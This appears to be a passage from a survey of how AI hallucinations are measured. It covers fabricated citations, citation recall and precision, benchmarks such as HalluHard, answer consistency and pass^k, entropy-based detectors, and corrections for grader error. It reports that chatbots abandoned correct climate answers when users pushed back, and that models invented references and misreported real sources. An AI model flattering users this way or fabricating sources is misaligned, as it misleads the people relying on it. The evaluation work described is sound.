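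One test checked the web addresses that ten systems, now superseded, cited in answers to 100 research questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research cited 11,309 addresses, of which 13.3% were hallucinated and another 5.2% were out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.0% of 641 addresses. Separating hallucinated addresses from out-of-date ones also helps to explain the errors. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research tool had once worked, which suggests that its search index was out of date. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, every dead link appeared to be invented.

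Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated, which pushes the rates up. The check is easy to automate. When three newer models could run it on their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%.

References to books and articles are harder to check, because no catalogue is complete and any detail of a reference may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references. Manual checks confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. One gave the title and venue of a real paper but listed entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field.

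In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five reference-checking programs on 104 references they had verified by hand, of which 33 were faulty and 71 were sound.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
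| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The programs flag many real works because they misread PDF files and the databases they search are incomplete. False alarms would be an even bigger problem in ordinary use, where faulty references are much rarer than in this test. If 30 references in 10,000 were hallucinated, RefChecker would catch about 29 at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 5,000 sound references. Badalova and Mayr therefore recommend the programs only for a first screening, with a person checking the flagged references.

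### Counting hallucinated references in academic papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided false alarms by estimating the total number of hallucinated references instead of judging references individually. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in two large indexes of research, then in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, a small and steady share of titles had no match, mostly because of garbled text or works missing from the indexes. The researchers used that share as a baseline and attributed the later increase to hallucination.

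By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three sites where researchers post papers before peer review. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review.

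The estimate assumes that the unmatched share would have stayed level without language models. arXiv papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing had higher rates, which supports the estimate. Other features of the method make the count too low. It searches only for titles, so it would accept the computing reference with the wrong authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar lists several papers citing it, even if nobody can find the work itself. A hallucinated reference could therefore pass once enough authors had copied it.

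A stricter method gives a much smaller number. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for individual fabricated references. They found 4,046 in papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice the audit's total for more than three years.

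Much of this gap probably comes from differences in what each study could detect. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with an identifying number. It counted a reference as fabricated if the number led to a different work and the title could not be found in the main databases. According to Practical Neurology, the audit estimated how many of its detections were correct, but not how many fabrications it missed. Neither study proves that a chatbot produced any particular reference. Fraud and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, are other possible causes. The same kind of error appears in court filings (covered in a later section).

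### Citation recall and citation precision

Two studies from 2023 introduced the usual measures of support and coverage. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. They defined

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a source}},$$

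$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}.$$

A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole statement but all its citations do so together. In an invented example, a search tool answers a question about a bridge with five statements and six citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | What they say | Fully supported | Citations that count |
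|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Larkford Bridge opened in 1931. | Town history | It opened in 1931 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. It is 240 metres long and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | Town history, traffic survey | The history gives the length and the survey gives the traffic | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3. It closed for repairs in 2019. | Council notice | It closed in 2018 | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. The repairs cost £4 million. | Newspaper, town history | The newspaper gives the cost, but the history ends in 1990 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
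| 5. Lorries can use it again. | None | | No | None |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. If every citation had to support its whole statement alone, precision would drop to 2/6, or 33%. The tool could raise precision to 100% by deleting the council notice from statement 3 and the town history from statement 4, but recall would stay at 60%, so an evaluator needs both scores.

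Recall combines two of the four checks, since statement 3 fails on support and statement 5 on coverage. Neither score measures the quality of the sources. If the newspaper had printed an estimate before the work began, and the final bill was £6 million, statement 4 would still count as fully supported.

In the 2023 audit, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates both measures by using an entailment model instead of people. For recall, ALCE joins the passages cited for a statement and tests whether together they imply it. For precision, it rejects a citation if the cited passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement just as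 well without it. The systems tested in these studies are long out of date, but later frameworks still use versions of the two measures.

### HalluHard and full-text checking

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) separates failed references from unsupported content. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half of them famous (over 1,000 citations) and half obscure (5 to 30).

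To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each subject except programming and sampled five claims per answer, which gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. A program searches for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds, downloads the full text of promising sources, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages. GPT-5 mini then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either test.

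In one example, an answer says that the SimpleQA questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced them. The reference is correct, but the paper doesn't support the claim, because it requires questions whose answers don't change over time. A grader that only checked whether the paper exists would miss this error.

Two people independently labelled just over 120 claims from ten research answers. The automatic grader agreed with their joint verdict on 97% of references and 88% of content. SAFE, which reads only the short excerpts in search results, agreed with it on 94% of references and 82% of content. The two people agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content, so the automatic grader is weaker at checking content than at checking references.

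The table shows hallucination rates as a percentage of claims, except for programming, where the grader fails the whole answer if it finds a non-existent package or function.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
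| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both models' average hallucination rates, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on programming. The HalluHard *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* ranks these two models with search as the strongest configurations, though both now have successors. It gives both rates as about 30%, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.

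For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed. Subtracting that from the total leaves the claims that cite a real work correctly but misreport what it says:

| Model | Failed reference | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
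| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With search, both models cited far fewer false references. But GPT-5.2 misreported real sources almost as often as before, while Opus 4.5 did so half as often. Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The models could not open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are available mainly in that format. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. Opus 4.5 may therefore have scored better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, which are not always the best for a research question.

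Outside programming, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, so single-question tests would miss some of the problem. More reasoning did not steadily lower the rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

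In a separate test of 350 short questions, models declined to answer more often when the artwork or paper they were asked about was made up than when it was real but obscure. Tests that use only made-up items, as part of HalluLens does, may therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

HalluHard's rates are high partly because of its design. Without search, a model has to recall the details of specialised works from memory and name the source of each one, which few users would ask it to do. A true claim also counts as hallucinated if its reference is wrong. However, the program extracts only claims that come with a reference, so HalluHard checks whether sources exist and support the claims but doesn't penalise a model for leaving claims uncited.

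### An audit of AI search and deep research tools

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited answers collected from the public websites of four AI search engines and five deep research tools, including versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and You.com. Its software splits each answer into statements and builds two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source the answer lists. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources a model grader judged to support it.

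Comparing the grids gives citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement. This measure is close to citation precision. The grids also show which statements no listed source supports, and which cite the wrong source when another listed source supports them. The audit needed about 80,000 comparisons between a statement and a source.

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. In the deep research versions, 74.6% of You.com's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's lacked support from any listed source. These two figures may be unreliable, because the grader's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 comparisons. The software also could not read about 15% of the pages, often because of a paywall, so statements that relied on them could count as unsupported. If only 2.5% of Perplexity's statements had support, its citation accuracy could reach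 40% only if those statements contained a large share of its citations.

The audit also included debate questions worded to favour one side. GPT-5's deep research tool gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers, and Copilot's did so in 94.8%. An answer with accurate citations can still be one-sided if it leaves out opposing sources. In a study by European broadcasters of AI answers about news (covered in a later section), journalists judged the sourcing themselves.

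### Judging whether a source deserves trust

Source quality is the least standardised of the four checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that follows a claim from the citation to the relevant passage and then to the reliability of the source. Quality depends on the question being asked, unlike whether a source exists or supports a claim. A Reddit discussion may be the best source on a fault in a video game but a poor one on the dose of a medicine. Rao and colleagues found that 18.2% of the citations in GPT-5.1's answers to expert questions led to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for two rival models. They counted those links as working, but a working link can still lead to an unsuitable source.

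Standards also differ between fields and change over time. A historian may want a document from the period, while a doctor wants the latest guideline. HalluHard takes its medical questions from guidelines available before 2023, so that models will probably have seen them in training. A model that accurately cites one of these guidelines passes, even if a newer edition has replaced it.

Evaluators rely on proxies for a source's quality because they are easier to measure. They may use a list of approved websites, a rating of news outlets, the type of publisher, the publication date, or whether the work was peer-reviewed. For academic sources, they can also use citation counts or the journal's rank. Software can look up most of these quickly, but none of them shows whether the source is right about the specific claim it is cited for.

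Critics object that proxies such as reputation and citation counts favour established outlets, because both take years to build. A local newspaper that broke a story may rank below a national one that repeated it, and a new study may rank below the famous paper it corrects. AI tools may already have a similar bias. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with similar papers that had none. Even the real references in the first group tended to cite more productive and more highly cited authors. A benchmark that measured quality by citation counts would reward this tendency.

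Without any proxy, though, a benchmark would treat an anonymous advertising site and a national statistics office as equally trustworthy. In a more careful design, specialists would decide, for each question, which sources are acceptable and which should take precedence if they conflict, similar to the conflict policy that Liu and colleagues ask for. A local newspaper could then outrank a national one where it has better evidence. But this would cost far more than looking up a website on a list, and the specialists would sometimes disagree.

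## Inconsistency: asking the same question again, or in other words

Most of the tests described so far score one answer per question. A chatbot user also sees one answer, but might get a different one by asking again an hour later. To measure this inconsistency, an evaluator has to ask the question more than once and compare the answers.

| What changes | Example | Why the answers may differ |
|---|---|---|
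| The run | The same prompt, sent twice | The software picks each token partly at random |
| The wording | "Is the invoice overdue?" and "Has the payment date passed?" | Different input gives different token probabilities |
| The turn of the conversation | The user replies "Are you sure?" | Earlier messages become part of the input |
| The date | The same prompt on Sunday and on Monday | The company updates the model, a search finds new pages, or the facts change |

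These sources of variation overlap. Answers from Sunday and Monday also come from separate runs, so an evaluator who asks once a day can't tell a change in the product from random variation. Asking several times each day would separate the two.

A model is consistent if its answers mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, for example if it always gives the same wrong date. Some measures therefore count only repeated correct answers, while others count any agreement. The distinction between consistency and accuracy also applies to essay-marking software, covered in the first section on education.

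### One success or no failures

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. It comes from programming tests, where a user can run several programs and keep one that works. The stricter pass^k is the chance that all $k$ attempts are correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), a test in which a model acts as a customer service agent for a shop or an airline. Pass^k suits this kind of work because a shop can't process a refund four times and keep the best result. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

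If a model has the same probability $p$ of being right on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

At $p = 0.97$ the two measures move apart quickly:

| Attempts | At least one correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 88.5% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 61% |

The same arithmetic applies to a job with many parts. In a document-processing test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a model passes a document only if it answers all 15 questions about that document correctly. Drex Max v1.1 answered 97% of the questions correctly but passed only 63% of the documents, which matches $0.97^{15}$.

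However, repeated attempts at the same question are seldom independent. One model might have a 97% chance of being right on every question, while another is always right on 97 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other three. Both have an accuracy of 97%, so a single-attempt score can't distinguish them. But the first has a pass^4 of 88.5%, while the second has a pass^4 of 97% because its errors all fall on the same three questions.

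In practice nobody knows $p$, so an evaluator runs a question $n$ times, counts the $c$ correct answers and works out what share of all possible sets of $k$ runs would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose a model is right in five of six runs. Any four of those runs include a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Of the 15 ways to choose four runs, only five avoid the failure, so pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

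### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of this kind is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November. It put 544 easy prompts to 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original "seed" prompt and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The variants keep the task and its difficulty, but the right answer may change, so the prompts in a family are very similar questions, not rewordings of the same one.

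The main score is family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers, four for each of the four prompts. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and multiplied the four values of pass^4:

$$\text{family pass}^4 = \prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

One failure in a family's 24 runs cuts its family pass^4 score to 33%. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning at least one success in 16 attempts. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%.

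That score is much lower than their accuracy but much higher than it would be if the answers were independent. The table compares the measured score with two calculations from the published figures. The first treats all 16 answers as independent, and the second uses the measured pass^4 for single prompts and treats only the four prompts as independent of each other.

| Model | Single attempt | Predicted, 16 independent answers | Predicted, four independent prompts | Measured family pass^4 |
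|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

If failures were fully independent, the average would be about 60%. The actual average is higher because models fail repeatedly on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts it failed in only some runs.

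Failing one prompt is a weak predictor of failing the other three in its family. For each of the top five models, a score predicted by treating the prompts as independent falls within about three points of the measured score. A small change in a name or a picture often decides the result, whereas models that lacked a skill would tend to fail the whole family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of the 108 runs on that variant, but only 11 runs on the other three prompts combined.

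Small differences in accuracy also become large differences in this score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals account for part of that gap. Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and counting those refusals as correct would have raised its family score from 63.0% to about 67%.

The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models on a test panel had failed it at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way with seven models. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out later, but they may share their predecessors' weaknesses. People also made mistakes on the questions. A seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of four people solved it, and 91% of individual answers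 to the remaining seeds were right. Nobody asked these people the same question repeatedly, so the exam has no human score to compare with family pass^4.

The results also do not transfer directly to written answers. A model grader attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture, and a second grader attributed 72%. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on families without pictures and 64% to 89% on families with them. Extra reasoning helped mostly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high increased its family score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

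### Moving the options and turning the question round

AA-Symmetry, a test by Artificial Analysis, comes closer to asking one question in several wordings. It launched in November 2026 with 120 questions and 440 variations. A variation may reorder the answer options, swap their labels or negate a yes-or-no question, and the model should make the equivalent choice.

The test mainly covers decision models, which Artificial Analysis describes as models that choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. A company might use one to send a customer's complaint to the right department. A question scores 0 if the most probable option changes between its forms. Otherwise the score depends on how far the probability of that option moves. With $K$ options, a probability $p$ becomes

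$$\frac{p-1/K}{1-1/K},$$

so that a blind guess counts as 0 and certainty as 1. The score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest of these values.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that an invoice is overdue. When asked whether the invoice is *not* overdue, it answers "no" with 70% probability. Both answers imply that the invoice is overdue, but the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the question scores 0.6. If the probability of "no" had been 45%, the model would have contradicted itself and scored 0.

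In the launch results, Mammoth 27B gave the same answer across all variations for 99% of questions, Drex Max v1.1 for 91%, GLiDE v1.2 for 88% and Clef for 67%. Artificial Analysis attributes the lead of Mammoth and a related model to their repeatedly choosing "I don't know" with high confidence. A model that always declined to answer would get a perfect symmetry score, so the score means little without an accuracy score.

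A different model led a newer version of the test in December. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) gives Snap 1.3 a symmetry score of 92 and calls it consistent on 69% of questions. These figures seem to conflict, since a changed answer scores 0 and a model averaging 92 can have changed its answer on at most 8% of questions. The 69% apparently also requires the model's confidence to stay steady. A reader comparing "consistency" figures needs to know whether the tester counted only changed answers or also changes in confidence.

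### Changing an answer under pressure

When a user disputes an answer, the objection becomes part of the model's input. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a study of chatbots' answers about climate change. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026), all 15 models abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) reports that the researchers started from correct answers and then disagreed repeatedly, but cautions that the result doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

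The headline figure of "all 15 models" depends on how many times the researchers objected. A model that gave way to only 5% of objections, independently each time, would have a 92% chance of giving way at least once in 50. The share of answers that changed after one objection, or the number of objections it took, would be easier to compare between models.

A fair test also has to challenge wrong answers. If evaluators challenged only correct answers, a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though a user could not get it to correct a real mistake.

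### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests whether chatbots' answers change over time. Its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, defines a chatbot as consistent if the substance of its answer stays the same from day to day and however the question is worded. The other criteria are factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility.

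For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. According to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, there were five models. Fact-checkers then marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against answers written in advance. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

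Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More persistent problems would not have made the answers inconsistent. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and some gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

A change in the answer from one day to the next can be a good sign. If the government raises an allowance on Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's figure is consistent but wrong. Full Fact's separate criterion for timeliness covers this, but someone has to keep the benchmark answers up to date, because automatically comparing Monday's answer with Sunday's would not be enough.

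### Detecting hallucinations without a reference

Inconsistency is a fault to measure, but it can also serve as a warning sign when there is no reference answer. A model tends to give a well-documented fact in every run, while its answers tend to vary on subjects that its training text barely covers.

Wei and colleagues asked models each SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. An evaluator can therefore use an answer's frequency in place of the model's stated confidence and check calibration in the same way.

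SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies the idea to long answers. It sends the original prompt to the model several more times and compares each sentence of the first answer with the new answers. In one version, a language model checks whether each new answer supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and unclear as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If three of 20 new answers support the claim that someone studied in Leeds and the other 17 don't, the sentence scores 0.85 and is probably a hallucination.

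Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages about people, written by GPT-3. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so flagging sentences at random would have been right about 73% of the time. The best version's precision averaged 93% across flagging thresholds. Passages with so many errors make a detector's precision look high, and newer models make far fewer errors.

Semantic entropy puts a number on the disagreement between short answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Their method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, using an entailment model. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, given the question. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, a simple version of the measure is

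$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g.$$

Suppose an evaluator asks a model ten times where Ilse Marrow, an invented painter, was born. Six answers name Graz, in different words ("Graz", "She was born in Graz", "the Austrian city of Graz"), three name Linz and one names Vienna.

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graz | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Linz | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Vienna | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
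| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if they all differed. The answers must be grouped by meaning, because a program that compared strings would calculate 2.30 for ten different wordings even if every answer named Graz.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, it had a 79% chance of giving a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The chance was 69% for entropy without the grouping and would be 50% for guessing. For long texts, they split the answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

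The method is slow and expensive because it needs several extra answers for every question. Some correct answers also vary. Asked to name a French river, a model might output the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône in three runs, and the entropy would be high although every answer was right.

### When the model repeats the error

If all ten answers had named Linz, the entropy would be $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, whether or not the painter was born there. A method that relies only on disagreement between runs can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Such errors likely include repeating the superstitions that TruthfulQA tests for.

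Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, meaning wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, and exclude errors a model learned from faulty training text. Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for errors that persist, which is almost the opposite.

Repeated errors also make the answers that pass the detector look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model repeats half of those errors every time it is asked. A perfect detector of disagreement would remove the other 50 wrong answers. Of the remaining 950, 50 would still be wrong, and they would look as reliable as the correct ones.

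*Humanity's First Exam* suggests that repeated failure on the same prompts may make up a larger share of errors as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 for single prompts were 97.9% and 97.5%, so it failed about 2% of the prompts nearly every time and rarely failed any of the others. Asking again may still reveal some of these failures, because a model that miscounts an object six times may give six different numbers. But if it gives the same wrong number every time, its answers have an entropy of 0, and entropy would not reveal the error.

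Changing the wording between runs exposes some of these errors, though it can also create them. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for questions that a model could consistently answer correctly. A trivial change to the prompt sometimes made the model give a wrong answer with high certainty. Existing methods of reducing hallucinations worked less well on these cases than on others.

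Other re-tests, including *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, also 2025), cast doubt on how well the detectors work even on ordinary errors. Many earlier studies had decided which answers were wrong by counting the words they shared with a reference answer, which is a poor test because a long correct answer may share few of its words with a short reference. When Janiak and colleagues used a model grader that agreed better with human judgments, the measured performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some of the complex methods.

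In *Verify when Uncertain*, from the same year, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues found that methods that compare a model's answers only with each other were already close to the best result possible with that information. They got better results by also comparing the answers with those of a second model. This helps when the two models make different mistakes. It would have helped little with the spatial puzzle that 15 of 18 models failed if those models had given the same wrong answer.

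## How far the graders and the test sets can be trusted

Most hallucination scores depend on a grader's verdicts and on labels or answers that people prepared in advance, and both contain mistakes. Even without these mistakes, a score from a few hundred questions would be imprecise. Evaluators can measure each of these problems and correct for some of them.

### Measuring agreement between graders

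To validate a model grader, an evaluator usually starts by having two people label the same answers independently, then compares the grader's labels with theirs. If the two people often disagree, their labels are a poor standard for judging the grader.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when errors are rare. In this invented example, two people label 100 answers:

| | B: hallucinated | B: sound | Total |
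|---|---|---|---|
| A: hallucinated | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: sound | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A and B agree on 90 answers. But a program that called every answer sound would also agree with A on 90. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Each person flagged 10% of the answers, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The program's kappa is 0. If each person had flagged half the answers and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. A raw agreement figure, such as the 88% for AbstentionBench's grader, is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

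People agree even less about exactly which words are wrong. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts that several annotators had marked and scored each annotator as a detector, using the majority of the others as the reference. The average score was 0.65 out of 1 when they counted shared characters, and 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly. A detector that scores 0.65 by shared characters on these texts agrees with the annotators about as much as they agree with one another. Belikova and Rykov propose a more forgiving metric that accepts any marked passage inside the annotated one, but a detector can get full marks on it by marking a single character there.

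### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

A grader can miss hallucinations and flag sound claims. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims it passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 hallucinated claims and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so the evaluator reports a hallucination rate of 12.5% instead of 10%.

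If $h$ is the true rate, $r$ the reported rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, then

$$r = sh + (1-t)(1-h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{r+t-1}{s+t-1}.$$

Here that gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. The same grader distorts other rates by different amounts:

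| True rate | Hallucinated claims flagged, share of all claims | Sound claims flagged, share of all claims | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| 40% | 32% | 3% | 35% |

With this grader, even a model that never hallucinated would have a reported hallucination rate of 5%. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 2%, an 80% reduction, the reported rate would fall by only 48%.

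The correction also adds uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates from a limited number of human labels. If people labelled 100 hallucinated and 100 sound claims, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15% for the true rate. The usual interval around the uncorrected 12.5% is narrower, at about 10.5% to 14.5%, but it does not contain the true rate.

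People could instead use the same effort to mark 200 randomly chosen claims without a model grader. If they found the true rate of 10%, the interval would be about 6% to 14%, narrower than the corrected one. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven model graders they tested was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

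With very few human labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it had only three human labels for missing items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on everything else it marks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used those error rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of these compared two human reviewers, but the labelled sample included no pairs of that kind. The study calls the assumption of equal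 accuracy "plausible but untested".

Correcting for grader error can favour the wrong model if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose a grader flags 80% of model A's hallucinated claims but only 60% of model B's, and 5% of the sound claims from each. If A's true hallucination rate is 20% and B's is 24%, the reported rates are 20% and 18.2%, so B wrongly appears better. Correcting both with error rates measured on A leaves A at 20% but lowers B to 17.6%, which widens B's false lead.

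Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data on biology questions that correcting two models' scores with labels for only one model's answers gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from every model in a comparison, which requires much of the labelling that a shared correction would avoid.

### When people re-judge the labels

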